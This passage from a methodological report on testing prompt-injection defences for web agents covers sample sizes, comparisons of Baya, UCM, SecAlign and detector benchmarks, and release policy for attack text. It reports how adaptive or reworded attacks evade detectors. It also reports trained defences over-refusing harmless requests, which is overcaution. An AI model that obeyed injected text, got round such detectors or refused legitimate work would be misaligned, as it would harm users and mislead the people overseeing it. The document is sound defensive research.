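A team can check its whole procedure by comparing an agent with itself, as in the null test described in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). The team runs the undefended agent twice on every case and analyses the two sets of results as if they came from different defences. A clear difference would point to a fault in the set-up or the analysis, such as an environment that didn't reset properly.

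### Choosing the number of cases in advance

To plan a paired test, a team has to estimate the smallest difference worth detecting, $\delta$, and the share of cases on which the defences will disagree, $\psi$. A small pilot can provide a rough value for $\psi$. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, the number of independent cases is approximately

$$N \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.84\sqrt{\psi-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

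With the example's 12% disagreement and 6-point difference, this comes to about 260 cases, and the exact test needs slightly more. With the original 100 cases, the chance of detecting a difference of that size was at most 40%. Detecting a 3-point difference with the same disagreement needs about 1,040 cases.

Bjarnason and colleagues publish a table of the number of runs needed to detect an improvement on a fixed set of 500 tasks. At their median variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs of each agent on all 500 tasks, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These numbers don't account for luck in the choice of tasks. They also depend on the size of the benchmark. With 100 equally unpredictable tasks, detecting a 2-point improvement would take about 44 runs.

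A team comparing defences should write down the number of cases, the number of runs and the main comparison before it sees any results. If it keeps adding cases until $p$ falls below 0.05, it will find a difference where none exists much more than 5% of the time.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The obvious objection to repeated runs is cost. Aggarwal and colleagues estimate that running GPT-5.4 once through one benchmark of long computer tasks costs about $4,000. Few academic teams could afford to do that ten times for each of several defences. But the same budget can produce quite different amounts of evidence, depending on how it is spent.

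Suppose a team can afford 1,200 runs, or 600 for each of two defences. At Saban's upper estimate of $0.50 per run, these would cost $600. The table uses the variances from the earlier example, split equally between cases and runs.

| Different cases | Runs of each case per defence | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 1.4 points |
| 300 | 2 | 1.7 points |
| 200 | 3 | 2.0 points |
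| 100 | 6 | 2.6 points |

If suitable cases already exist, the team should use as many different ones as possible before repeating any. New cases usually cost something to write and check, however. If a new case costs $c_{\text{case}}$ and running both defences on it once costs $c_{\text{run}}$, the best number of repetitions is

$$R^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{case}}}{c_{\text{run}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{case}}}}.$$

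If the variance within cases equals the variance between them, and a new case costs as much as nine such pairs of runs, three repetitions per case are best. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) applies the same rule to scores of single models on coding problems, where the variance within problems was 0.28 times the variance between them. Repetition became worthwhile there once a new problem cost more than about 3.5 runs. It may be worthwhile at a lower cost ratio when comparing defences, because pairing removes the difficulty that both defences share and so tends to leave less variance between cases.

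Any design needs some repeated runs, because the variation between runs can't be estimated from one run per case. A team could run every case once per defence, then rerun a random third of them twice. It shouldn't repeat only the cases that its own defence failed. Some of those failures were bad luck and will disappear on a second try, while lucky successes won't be retested, which biases the results in the defence's favour.

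Researchers can also save money by repeating only part of a large experiment. *PersonaTrail* (2026), a benchmark on live websites, covers six models and four methods. Its authors judged three runs of everything too expensive, so they repeated the test for only two of the models and found standard deviations of at most 1.4 points. Random variation between runs is therefore unlikely to explain the larger gaps in their results, but the repeats don't cover the other four models or the effect of the choice of tasks.

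A smaller set of tasks can work too, but there is no standard fraction. Aggarwal and colleagues looked for the smallest subsets that kept agents in nearly the same order as the full benchmark, and needed 50 of 295 tasks for one desktop benchmark and 52 of 63 for another. They chose the tasks using the successes and failures of ordinary agents, so such a subset might leave out the few attacks that distinguish two strong defences. For an attack test, a random sample that includes every site and template is safer.

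## How can defences of different kinds be tested side by side?

In a paired test, the tester swaps one defence for another and changes nothing else. This works for two filters that scan pages for the same agent. It works less well when one defence is a retrained model and the other replaces the agent's entire way of working, because the tester then has to change the model or the harness too.

### Where each kind of defence acts

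Most published defences act in one of four places.

| Kind of defence | Example | What the harness must supply | Usual costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | SecAlign | Input that separates the user's request from page content, in the format used in training | Worse performance on ordinary tasks, unnecessary refusals |
| Detecting or cleaning hostile content | BrowseSafe-Guard | Each page as text, screenshot or both, and a set response to an alarm | False alarms, lost content, extra model calls |
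| Restricting actions by rules | Progent | A pause before each action, and a description of the action that a rule can check | Blocked legitimate actions, rules to write for each site or task |
| Planning before reading untrusted pages | Baya | A full list of the operations each site offers, before the run starts | Preparation of each site, slow planning, some impossible tasks |

Whether a defence works at all can depend on the harness. A rule against purchases is easy to apply to an action called "place order", but it is useless against "click at position 412, 380" unless the harness can identify what is at that position.

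Some defences combine these approaches. Chow and colleagues compared Baya with one of them, Untrusted Content Masking (UCM). In UCM, a separate model reads any hidden part of the page that the agent needs and returns only a value of a fixed type. The main model still chooses its actions one at a time, as in an ordinary agent.

Each kind of defence also needs its own undefended baseline. For a detector, this is the same agent without the detector. For a trained model, it is the same model before the training, and for a set of rules, it is the same harness with every action allowed. A planning defence has no obvious baseline because it replaces the harness, so Chow and colleagues used two baselines.

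### Baya and its baselines

Baya's model writes a program from the user's task and documentation of the site's operations, then tests it on made-up site responses. A separate process runs the program on the real site. If the program fails, the model receives a restricted error message and can revise the program up to three times. Text from a page can fill in a value or select one of the program's existing branches, but it can't add an operation.

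| Agent | Utility | ASR on WASP | Seconds per task | Model cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 | $0.70 |
| Undefended, browser and site interfaces | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 | $0.34 |
| Undefended, browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 | $0.16 |
| UCM | 75.3% | 0% | 469 | $4.01 |

The UCM row comes from GitLab alone, so its utility, time and cost can't be ranked against those of the other rows.

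The ASR column counts agents that the attack diverted, which is WASP's intermediate measure. Agents rarely went on to achieve the attacker's final goal. In tests of three models on two sites, the browser-only agent never did so, and the agent with site interfaces did so in only one of the six combinations, at a rate of 5.6%. Baya therefore prevented many diversions, but almost no attacks would have been completed without it.

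The utility and ASR columns also cover different sets of models, because DeepSeek V4 Flash replaced GPT-5.6 Luna in the security tests. The attacks diverted the browser-only agent in about half of its DeepSeek runs, and those runs account for nearly two thirds of the agent's 25.5% average ASR.

Baya's advantage in utility disappears in the attacked runs. Averaged over the six combinations, Baya completed 75.0% of the user's tasks, the browser-only agent 79.7% and the agent with interfaces 74.5%. The browser-only agent's lead of about 5 points may not mean much, because these tasks differ from those in the utility column and WASP pairs many attacks with only a few user tasks. But a reader who saw only the overview table would expect Baya to be well ahead.

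Baya's 0% results largely from its design. In 616 of 627 runs on ordinary tasks, no language model read any content from the site, so a hostile sentence there could not have influenced one. Further attacks of the same kind would add little evidence. An adaptive attacker would do better to test Baya's assumptions, such as the assumption that error messages never repeat text written by outsiders. Chow and colleagues exclude sites that break this assumption from their threat model.

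### Where Baya's higher utility comes from

After the earlier decomposition, a gap of 11.1 points remained between Baya and the undefended agent with the same site interfaces. Most of this gap comes from the forum, where Baya led by about 40 points or more with every model. On the other three sites together, Baya led by about 4 points (76% against 72%), but the undefended agent was slightly ahead with Gemini 3.5 Flash and about 6 points ahead with GPT-5.6 Luna. A benchmark with fewer forum tasks could have produced a tie.

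Planning in advance doesn't explain the gain by itself either. An earlier version of Baya also planned before reading any pages, but wrote its plans in a fixed data format instead of program code. It completed about 59% of the same tasks, fewer than the undefended agent with interfaces. Baya's models also worked inside coding tools such as Claude Code, while the undefended agents called the models directly. A useful third baseline would be an agent that writes programs in the same coding tools but can look at live pages as it writes.

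### Tasks, scorers and hand-built interfaces

Chow and colleagues started with 623 single-site tasks from WebArena-Verified, excluding all 31 tasks that involve more than one site. They removed 42 of the 623 as ambiguous or impossible to complete reliably, which left 581.

A team that removes tasks from its own comparison can unintentionally favour its own system. In the worst case, if Baya had failed all 42 tasks removed as unclear and the undefended agent with interfaces had completed them all, Baya would still have led by about 72% to 69%. If the same had also happened with the 31 multi-site tasks, the undefended agent would have led by about a point. Removing the unclear tasks therefore can't explain Baya's lead, but the results support a claim only about single-site tasks.

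Baya can change a site without sending the browser request that the official scorer checks for, so Chow and colleagues used the agent's answer or the final state of the site instead. If a task was to open a certain page, the agent had to report something that appears only on that page.

The undefended agents could pass either by meeting these checks or by making a valid browser request that the official scorer accepted, while Baya could pass only by meeting the checks. This gave the undefended agents a small advantage. When exactly equal scoring is impossible, a team testing its own defence should make the rules slightly easier for the systems it is compared with, as Chow and colleagues did.

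The site interfaces raise a harder problem because they depend on manual preparation that a user's agent would not have on an unfamiliar website. The forum's own programming interface covers only about a third of its tasks, so the researchers inspected the site by hand and wrote browser scripts for the missing operations. They did similar work on the other sites and added guidance about each site's quirks.

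Even if an undefended agent is given the same interfaces, this comparison doesn't show how much work they took to build or how well they would cover tasks the builders hadn't seen. To measure coverage, the builders could write the interfaces using one set of tasks, freeze them, and test them on another. Papers should also report the hours of preparation per site, for UCM's masking rules and ceLLMate's policies as well as Baya's interfaces.

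The choice of tasks can also hide a defence's limitations. Baya can't handle a request such as "read my manager's email and do what it says", because the necessary steps are in the untrusted text. Chow and colleagues cite an analysis that found no tasks of this kind in WebArena. Utility scores on WebArena therefore don't reflect the main limitation of planning in advance, though they do reflect many of the drawbacks of a filter or a retrained model. A comparison of different kinds of defence should include some tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads.

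### PIArena: eight defences in one format

A shared software platform can remove many of these differences, at least for defences that fit it. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents one for prompt injection. Each case contains the user's instruction, untrusted text, the attacker's task, reference answers for both tasks, and a category. An attack module produces the hostile text and inserts it at the beginning, middle or end of the untrusted text. Every defence has to return a response, whatever it does internally, and an evaluator scores that response for utility and attack success.

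When a detector raises an alarm, it returns a fixed rejection message. A cleaner removes the suspected attack and lets the model answer. This arrangement makes it easy to test a new defence against existing attacks or a new attack against existing defences.

*PIArena*'s main tests cover 13 task sets, including question answering, summarising and code completion. Most of its tasks aren't browser tasks, and the model usually reads one text and gives one answer. Seven of the eight defences tested are detectors or cleaners, and the eighth, SecAlign++, is a trained model. Defences that set rules for actions or make plans in advance would have little to apply to, because these tasks involve no actions.

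The averages below come from a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B. The adaptive attacker sees how the defended system responds.

| Defence | Utility without attack | ASR, static attack | ASR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 72% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | 0.74 | 4% | 86% |
| SecAlign++ | 0.58 | 7% | 21% |
| DataFilter | 0.63 | 22% | 58% |
| PromptArmor | 0.74 | 58% | 92% |
| DataSentinel | 0.55 | 12% | 45% |
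| PromptGuard | 0.66 | 25% | 92% |
| Attention Tracker | 0.15 | 0% | 1% |
| PIGuard | 0.72 | 22% | 79% |

PISanitizer looks best against the static attack, with almost no successful attacks and no loss of utility, but the adaptive attack defeats it in most cases. SecAlign++ resists the adaptive attack much better but has lower utility. Attention Tracker blocks almost all attacks, but it also blocks most legitimate work.

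Results also vary between task sets, so testing a defence only on short texts can miss failures on long ones. DataSentinel hardly affected utility on questions about short texts (0.99, against 1.00 without a defence), but reduced it from 1.00 to 0.08 on tasks that required finding a passage in a long document. PromptGuard stopped every static attack on the short texts, but 83% of static attacks succeeded when the task was to summarise long government reports.

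Utility combines several scoring methods, so an average of 0.74 doesn't mean that the model completed 74% of the tasks. SecAlign++ comes as a trained model, so it presumably replaced the Qwen model that the other defences protected. If so, its drop of 16 points includes the difference between the two models, and the right baseline would be the model it was trained from.

Utility under the adaptive attack is also exactly zero for every cleaner and for SecAlign++ on six of the task sets, even where only 2% of attacks succeeded. These zeros look more like missing measurements than real scores, so averages that include them probably understate how well the defences preserve utility.

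Geng and colleagues do not report utility under attack for detectors, because a flagged text gets no answer. This measure matters for web agents because if one hostile review makes a detector stop the agent, the reviewer has kept every user of that detector from shopping there, while a cleaner might have let them finish. Tests should therefore count a stopped run as an uncompleted task.

The defences were also tested on agent benchmarks. On AgentDojo, PISanitizer reduced the attack success rate from 42% to 7%. On WASP, the rate was 37% without it and 38% with it. But the WASP test used a single saved page per case and judged the model's next output, so it didn't measure what happens over a whole browser run.

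### What detectors catch on web pages

*WAInjectBench* covers a wider range of web content, testing 12 detectors on 991 malicious and 2,707 harmless pieces of text, and 2,022 malicious and 948 harmless images. The results for four of the text detectors depend considerably on the type of attack.

| Malicious text | PromptArmor | PromptGuard | DataSentinel | Any text detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
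| Page text with explicit instructions, from the EIA attack | 92% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Comments and issues from WASP | 61% | 0% | 0% | 61% |
| Text in pop-ups | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Page text without explicit instructions, from EIA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An average over these attacks depends mainly on how many examples of each the benchmark contains. Detection also depends on the type of input. Text detectors missed nearly all the pop-ups, but GPT-4o recognised 75% of them from screenshots. A fair test should therefore give each detector the input it was built for and report how the whole agent performed.

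Combining detectors improves coverage but adds false alarms. If any alarm from the five text detectors counts, 2.48% of harmless comments and issues trigger one. The pages in that part of the benchmark contain an average of 6.7 such pieces of text. If false alarms are independent, the share of harmless pages with at least one is

$$1-(1-0.0248)^{6.717}\approx 0.155,$$

or about 15.5%. Under the same assumption, an agent that reads five such pages would meet a false alarm in more than half of its runs.

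Real false alarms may cluster, however, and some will occur in runs that would have failed anyway. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran several guards, including their own browser guard, also called WARD, alongside an agent on 802 WebArena tasks. WebAgentGuard-8b had a false alarm rate of 13.1% over 7,605 steps, but reduced task success by only 7.9 percentage points. WARD's smaller version had a false alarm rate of 0.26% and reduced task success by 0.37 points. The loss in completed tasks is more useful to users than the false alarm rate, although the false alarm rate helps explain it.

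Detection rates from different papers can be hard to reconcile even when the detector and benchmark have the same names. *WAInjectBench* reports that PromptArmor caught 60.7% of the 84 WASP texts in the main test and 70.2% in a later experiment. Cao and colleagues report 98.8%. In Geng and colleagues' test, adding PromptArmor left the attack success rate on WASP unchanged at 37%.

PromptArmor is a set of instructions for a language model, so its results depend on which model runs it and how much of the page that model receives. False alarms may also explain part of the disagreement. In Cao and colleagues' pop-up test, PromptArmor's published accuracy and detection rate imply that it flagged about 88% of clean pages. In *WAInjectBench*, it flagged about 0.1% of harmless texts. A detector that flags nearly everything will catch nearly every attack, and Cao and colleagues' WASP test included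 no clean pages, so it could not measure false alarms.

Cao and colleagues also tested WARD with *PIArena*'s adaptive attack and report an average ASR of about 3%. Their figures for three rival defences match Geng and colleagues' published figures on every task set, so the shared platform apparently let them reuse those results instead of rerunning the tests. But their table doesn't report utility alongside the 3%, which matters because Attention Tracker achieved an even lower ASR by blocking most legitimate requests.

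### What a shared browser harness can standardise

BrowserGym gives browser agents a common interface to several web benchmarks, so different agents can receive the same kinds of observations and use the same actions. According to Chow and colleagues, DoomArena adds attacks that can evolve and be combined across environments such as BrowserGym. These tools can save researchers from rebuilding the task loop and the attacks for each paper.

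They make it easier to compare defences that work through the browser. Baya partly bypasses the browser, so a harness that defines an action as a click or keystroke can't represent everything it does. To accommodate all four kinds of defence, a harness needs to let a defence:

- replace the model;
- read or change a page before the agent receives it;
- approve or block an action before it runs;
- prepare a complete program from trusted information before the run.

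The harness should also record who could have written each part of a page. UCM needs this information to decide what to hide, and a tester needs it to check that an attack stays within the threat model. The scorer should judge the site's final state where possible, so that an agent gets credit however it completes the task.

### When a low ASR hides lost information

A defence can stop an attack by deleting text that the user needed. Suppose a user asks an agent to translate all the reviews of a kettle, and one review includes a sentence addressed to AI agents. The agent could obey the sentence, translate it like any other, or leave it out. The last two both count as resisting the attack, but leaving the sentence out makes the translation incomplete.

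*SecFid* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) scores security and fidelity separately. The security score is the share of cases in which the model doesn't carry out the injected instruction, and the fidelity score is the share in which it keeps the injected text as data for the user's task. The 1,168 cases cover translation, editing, extraction and counting, and are designed so that leaving out the injected text changes the answer.

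Without a defence, Llama 3.1 8B had a security score of 50.9% and a fidelity score of 92.3%. SecAlign raised its security to 99.3% but lowered fidelity to 73.9%. Another defence, Defensive Tokens, had almost the same security score as SecAlign, 98.1%, but a fidelity score of only 46.3%, a difference that attack success rate alone would not show.

Hermon and colleagues also looked at the 574 cases in which the undefended model had obeyed the attacker. With SecAlign, the model processed the text correctly in 54% of them and dropped it in 37%. With Defensive Tokens, the figures were 27% and 60%. These weren't browser tasks, but the researchers found a similar gap between security and fidelity in 252 scenarios with tool-using agents, where security ranged from 94% to 100% and fidelity from 32% to 73%.

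Lost information matters more for some web tasks than others. An agent that pays a bill can usually ignore a strange sentence on the page, but one that summarises complaints or forwards messages may need to include it. Developers may also be able to reduce the loss. When Hermon and colleagues trained a SecAlign model to prefer processing such text over dropping it, fidelity on an editing task rose from 46.5% to 83.2%, even though the training included no editing examples, and security stayed above 98%. They tried this with only one model.

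Defences can also refuse harmless requests that look like attacks. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) put two ordinary exam questions in the same prompt. A Llama 3 model trained with StruQ refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Without StruQ, the model refused the second only 4% of the time. A Mistral model with SecAlign refused the first question 1.1% of the time and the second 89.6%.

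The attack examples used in training often put the hostile instruction near the end, so the trained models may have learned to distrust whatever comes last. How serious this is for a web agent depends on the harness. Refusing the user's second request is normally a mistake, but if the harness puts that request in the part of the prompt reserved for page content, the refusal is what the training was meant to produce.

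Li and colleagues also tested filters on harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. Lakera Guard refused 9.1% of ordinary prompts and 58.5% of these. The researchers attribute increases of this size to the trigger words, but the two sets contain different prompts. Removing the words from the second set lowered Lakera Guard's refusal rate only to 47.7%, so most of the gap must have another cause. For ProtectAI's filter, removing the words lowered the rate from 53.9% to 23.8%, which is better evidence that the words were responsible.

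A test for false alarms should include harmless pages that resemble attacks, such as a security article, a software manual full of commands, or an email with several requests. If the test used only short, ordinary pages, a strict filter could appear to make almost no errors.

### A results table for every comparison

A comparison should report at least the measures below for the undefended agent and every defence. The figures are for GitLab with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main model, the only setting in which Chow and colleagues tested all four agents.

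| Measure | Undefended, browser only | Undefended, with site interfaces | Baya | UCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility without attack (154 tasks) | 64.9% | 77.3% | 92.9% | 75.3% |
| Utility with attack (48 cases) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ASR, agent diverted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ASR, attacker's goal reached | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| False alarms or legitimate actions blocked | none | none | not reported | not reported |
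| Seconds per task on GitLab | not reported | not reported | not reported | 469 |
| Model cost per task on GitLab | not reported | not reported | not reported | $4.01 |
| Hours of preparation for the site | none | not reported | not reported | not reported |

UCM could take up to 120 steps, while the undefended agents had to stop after 30. An undefended agent with 120 steps would be a better baseline for UCM.

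The security rows provide no evidence that either defence works, because the undefended agents also resisted all 48 attacks. DeepSeek V4 Flash would have been a more informative main model for this comparison, since the same GitLab attacks diverted its undefended browser agent 46% of the time.

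## What should be released, and what may be withheld?

Another team would have to rebuild the test before adding a defence to that table. How much of the test it can rebuild depends on what the first team published, and there are good reasons not to publish everything.

### What a second team needs

| Material | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Code for the harness, defence and attack, at a fixed version | The team rewrites parts from the paper's description and can't tell its own mistakes from faults in the defence |
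| Environment images, with checksums | Nobody can confirm that both teams ran the same copy of the sites |
| Starting data, such as accounts, posts and files | Tasks have different right answers or become impossible |
| Prompts and settings, including defaults, step limits and spending caps | A difference in settings looks like a difference between defences |
| Defence weights, rules or site policies | The team tests its own version of the defence |
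| Attack texts, or the attacker model and its starting texts | A low ASR may only mean that the substitute attacks are weak |
| Scorer code, judge prompt and judge snapshot | The same run can count as a success in one paper and a failure in the next |
| Trajectories and the outcome of every run | Readers can't rescore runs, run paired tests or look for errors |
| Costs and running times | Other teams can't plan a rerun or check that budgets were equal |
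| Licences | The team may have the files but no right to change or share them |

Published results depend even on those of these items that look like formalities. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested small open-weight models as assistants to network operators. When no defence was in place, its software had to tidy up 76.92% of the models' outputs before using them, often because a model had given an argument the wrong name. A team that wrote its own version of this step might reject many of those outputs as invalid and get a very different rate of unsafe actions.

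Papers should also disclose spending caps. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) attacked 19 models working in a computer terminal, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, 3.2%. But many of its runs stopped early because they hit a cost limit, and the researchers warn against treating the figure as evidence of robustness. If they hadn't disclosed the cap, Sonnet 4.6 would have looked like the safest model in the study.

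*INFUSE* also shows why readers need the outcome of every run. The number of attacked runs per model ranged from 94 to 1,977, so the models' averages cover different mixtures of tasks and attacks. With individual outcomes, a reader can compare two models on only the cases where both were tested.

The policies a defence enforces can be as important as its code. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, tested defences against attacks that corrupt the user's own task, for example by getting an agent to pay too large a refund. One of the defences, CaMeL, tracks where each value came from and lets only trusted sources set important ones, such as the amount of a payment. It cut the ASR from 17.0% to 1.3%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed from 95.3% to 13.3%. Zhang and colleagues wrote CaMeL's policies for their environment, and say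 that their results may not describe the original system. Another team would need those policies to find out whether they or CaMeL itself caused the loss of utility.

### How three recent benchmarks handled release

Zhang and colleagues put their data and code on GitHub and list exact model identifiers and run settings. They include their adapted versions of other people's defences only where the original licences allow it. For the rest, a second team has to get the original code and adapt it again, which may produce a different defence. Where the licence permits, researchers could at least publish their changes as a separate file and name the version of the original code they started from.

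The benchmark's licence allows only non-commercial use. This may discourage companies that sell browser agents from running it, although their products are the most exposed to attack.

Nguyen and colleagues' code is also on GitHub. Each of their 40 tasks comes with a container image, starting files, limits on steps and cost, a reference solution and a test program. Another team can therefore start from the same files and check that a task is solvable before running any agent.

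Shayoni and colleagues had prepared a full release, but their July 2026 manuscript gives no link because, they explain, one could reveal their identities to reviewers. They promise to publish the materials after acceptance, so readers can't check anything yet. The planned release is good because each result record would contain the proposed action, the defence's decision, the final action and whether the software had to tidy up the output, which is enough to recompute every rate in the paper. An anonymous repository would let them share these materials during review without revealing their identities, although the link might stop working.

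### A public repository may not run

Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, measured how often public code works for somebody else. He audited 104 papers on language models that reproduce or confirm known software vulnerabilities. He could reach a public artifact for 59 of them and tried to run 18 of those. Ten worked as released, one more worked after he installed missing software, and seven didn't finish.

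If the 18 sampled artifacts are typical, only about 35% of the 104 papers had an artifact that an outsider could run with at most a small repair. Because the sample is small, the share of public artifacts that run could be from about 39% to 80%. Common obstacles were missing or unusable lists of required software and a need for outside services or datasets. Two other artifacts became unavailable during the audit because they were shared through temporary links meant for anonymous review. The links worked when Chen first checked them but had expired when he tried to download the files.

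Even code that runs may not demonstrate what its authors claim. Chen ran all 102 cases of one benchmark, each meant to trigger a particular vulnerability. In 58 cases, the script named a different vulnerability from the one on its folder. He also took 30 cases that had signalled success and reran them on software in which the vulnerability had been fixed, and 20 still signalled success.

The equivalent check for a web-agent attack is to remove the injected text and run the case again. If the scorer still records a success, the text wasn't the cause, as happened with the agent SeeAct in Wu and colleagues' study. Chen describes his results as exploratory and worked alone in a different field, so his percentages may not apply to web agents. But his checks apply in the same order: whether the files exist, whether they run, whether they produce a result, and whether the result supports the paper's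 claim.

### What conferences check

Many computing conferences have a committee that tests authors' code and awards badges. Security conferences have different rules about who must take part.

USENIX made an availability check compulsory for its 2026 security symposium, one of the field's leading conferences. Authors must share their artifacts or justify leaving them out, and reviewers can reject a paper if they find the justification unconvincing. The files must be on a site that supports permanent storage, such as Zenodo. GitHub doesn't qualify, so Zhang and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues would also need to archive their repositories on a permanent site to pass this check. Submitting artifacts is optional at NDSS, another major security conference, and authors at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy can choose which artifact badges to seek.

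Even at USENIX, checking whether the files work is optional and happens after final papers are due. In the first 2026 cycle, final papers were due on January 15, and the committee's decisions on working code came on March 11. Readers of an accepted paper therefore know that the files existed, but not whether anybody had run them.

The conferences publish their results on a shared site, secartifacts.

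| Conference, 2026 | Available | Functional | Results reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDSS | 112 | 97 | 70 |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | 56 | 46 | 37 |

secartifacts gives 114 as the total number of artifacts evaluated for NDSS, so 61% of them earned the highest badge. The other 39% didn't necessarily fail, since some authors may never have asked for it. For the IEEE symposium, secartifacts lists no total.

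Machine-learning conferences have relied more on authors' own statements. NeurIPS, one of the largest, has long asked authors to complete a checklist about code, data and settings. Reviewers can read the answers but don't have to run anything.

It is unclear how much these committees improve artifacts. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) cites a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at four top security conferences. Only 40% came with artifacts, and introducing committees made no statistically significant difference to whether artifacts were available or worked. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites a study of top security conferences that found reproduction succeeded more often with artifact evaluation. Both findings could be right if committees help authors who already share their code but don't persuade others to start.

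*Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) cites research in which papers with ACM's availability badge were more likely to have artifacts that lasted. The badge may have caused this, or more careful authors may be more likely to apply for one. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) found that reproducibility problems persisted even among papers with badges, which made up 63 (9.8%) of those it examined.

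Thorough checks take a lot of work. According to *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (2026), the systems conference EuroSys needed 98 committee members in 2025, each typically handling one to three artifacts. The same paper criticises the badge criteria because they describe what a badge represents but not how to verify it. Reviewers may have to decide for themselves, for example, how far a rerun can differ from the published result. This decision is harder for web-agent studies, because reruns vary by chance and the provider may have changed the model. A reproduced badge for a study on a closed model is best read as showing that the result held in the month it was checked.

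Comparing defences also requires more than reproducing a result. Mirkovic and Balenson (2026), in *Living Artifacts Enabling Vertical Progress in Cybersecurity Research*, argue that artifact evaluation has improved the availability and quality of artifacts but hasn't yet increased their reuse. They want artifacts that run on public research infrastructure and that other teams can extend in new versions. For web agents, a second team could then add its own defence to a working test instead of only confirming the original numbers.

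### The case for and against publishing attack text

A second team that has the original attack text can repeat the test exactly and run the same text on an undefended agent to get a fair baseline. Otherwise the team has to approximate the text, as Saban did, and then try to interpret a result of zero.

An attack's wording can greatly change how often a detector catches it. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote their attacks to avoid a detector while keeping the same harmful goal, the share it caught fell from 98.9% to 74.3% for attacks on the agent's objective, and from 66.3% to 31.9% for attacks that misstated facts. A second team working only from a description of these attacks could easily get either figure. The wording mattered less for agents protected by a similar detector, where the attack success rate changed from 1.7% to 2.4% for the first kind and from 12.2% to 9.8% for the second.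 Releasing the exact text therefore seems most important when a detector is tested alone.

Text also needs to be released with the harness it was tested in. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in one harness and tried them in two others. Only 22.4% succeeded again. Some of the drop is probably due to choosing only cases that had already succeeded, since an attack that worked once by luck may fail on a second try even in the same harness.

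One reason to withhold attack text is that attackers could copy it. Zhang and colleagues argue that publishing theirs is low-risk because an attacker can plant text but can't control whether or when an agent reads it, and because each attack was written for the records and tools of a fictional organisation. The attacker's lack of control applies to nearly all indirect prompt injection, including attacks that do serious damage, so it isn't much help in deciding what to publish. The fictional setting is a better reason, since an attacker would have to rewrite these texts for a real target, and somebody able to do that probably gains little from the originals.

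That argument is weaker for text that an automated search has optimised against a current product, because an attacker may be able to use it with few changes. Releasing an attacker model is riskier still, because it can produce new text after the provider has blocked the published examples. I expect most hand-written benchmark text to be safe to release, but optimised text and attacker models need a case-by-case decision.

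The second reason to withhold attack text is that developers might train their defences on it, which would spoil the test rather than harm users. Publishing an attack does less damage to users once the provider has fixed the weakness, but developers can train on an old attack as easily as on a new one. If they do, the test needs new cases.

### Gated access, delayed release, hidden tests and redaction

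Gated access keeps the files in permanent storage, but people have to request them. USENIX recommends this for sensitive artifacts and requires authors to publish everything else. It works well for text that might help attackers, because a research team can still get the exact material. But the original authors usually decide who gets access, and they may stop answering requests or hesitate to help a team that hopes to beat their defence. A university or conference committee with published criteria would judge requests better.

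USENIX also lets authors apply for the functional and reproduced badges when their files can't be public. Committee members must keep the files confidential and may not retain them. This lets authors who withhold attack text get independent confirmation of their attack success rate, but it doesn't help a later team test a new defence.

Delayed release gives providers time to fix a weakness before the attack becomes public. It works poorly with closed models, which may be retired before the attack text is released. In *INFUSE*, Claude 3 Haiku was retired before Nguyen and colleagues had finished testing it, so they have 519 runs of that model with an attack but none without. Some providers give so little notice that even a six-month delay could make an exact rerun impossible. If a delay is necessary, researchers should deposit the files immediately with a fixed release date and let a few trusted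 teams run them in the meantime.

A third party can also keep a test set secret and run other people's defences on it. This is the best protection against training on the test, and it gives every defence the same harness and scorer. But developers have to hand over a working defence, and they learn a little from every score. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of a defence, each with a true ASR of 10%, to a test with 100 cases. If their results vary independently, the lowest score will be about 5% by luck. The third party can reduce this effect by limiting submissions and using a fresh set of cases for the final result.

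Testing closed models causes another leak, because every run sends the secret text to the model's provider, which may also sell one of the defences under test. Dong and colleagues call it "process leakage" when evaluation logs end up in training data. An agreement not to retain or train on the requests would help, though outsiders would struggle to verify it. The organiser could reserve some cases for open-weight models run on its own machines.

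Finally, authors can publish the outcome of every run but remove the attack text. Readers could still recalculate the attack success rate, compare defences case by case and see which kinds of attack succeeded. They couldn't rerun an attack or test a new defence, and they could only partly check the scorer. Authors would need to redact carefully, because the attack text appears in the recorded pages and the agent may repeat it in its reasoning. Publishing a checksum of each removed text would let readers confirm later that a released version is the original.

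| Approach | Exact rerun by outsiders | Test of a new defence | Protection against training on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | yes | yes | none |
| Gated access | approved teams | approved teams | partial |
| Delayed release | later, if the model survives | later | until release |
| Hidden test run by a third party | only by the third party | yes, by submission | strong, if nothing leaks |
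| Outcomes with redacted text | no | no | strong |

A benchmark could combine these approaches by publishing most of its hand-written attacks, restricting access to the optimised ones and keeping a small hidden set to check for overfitting.

### How public tests lose their value

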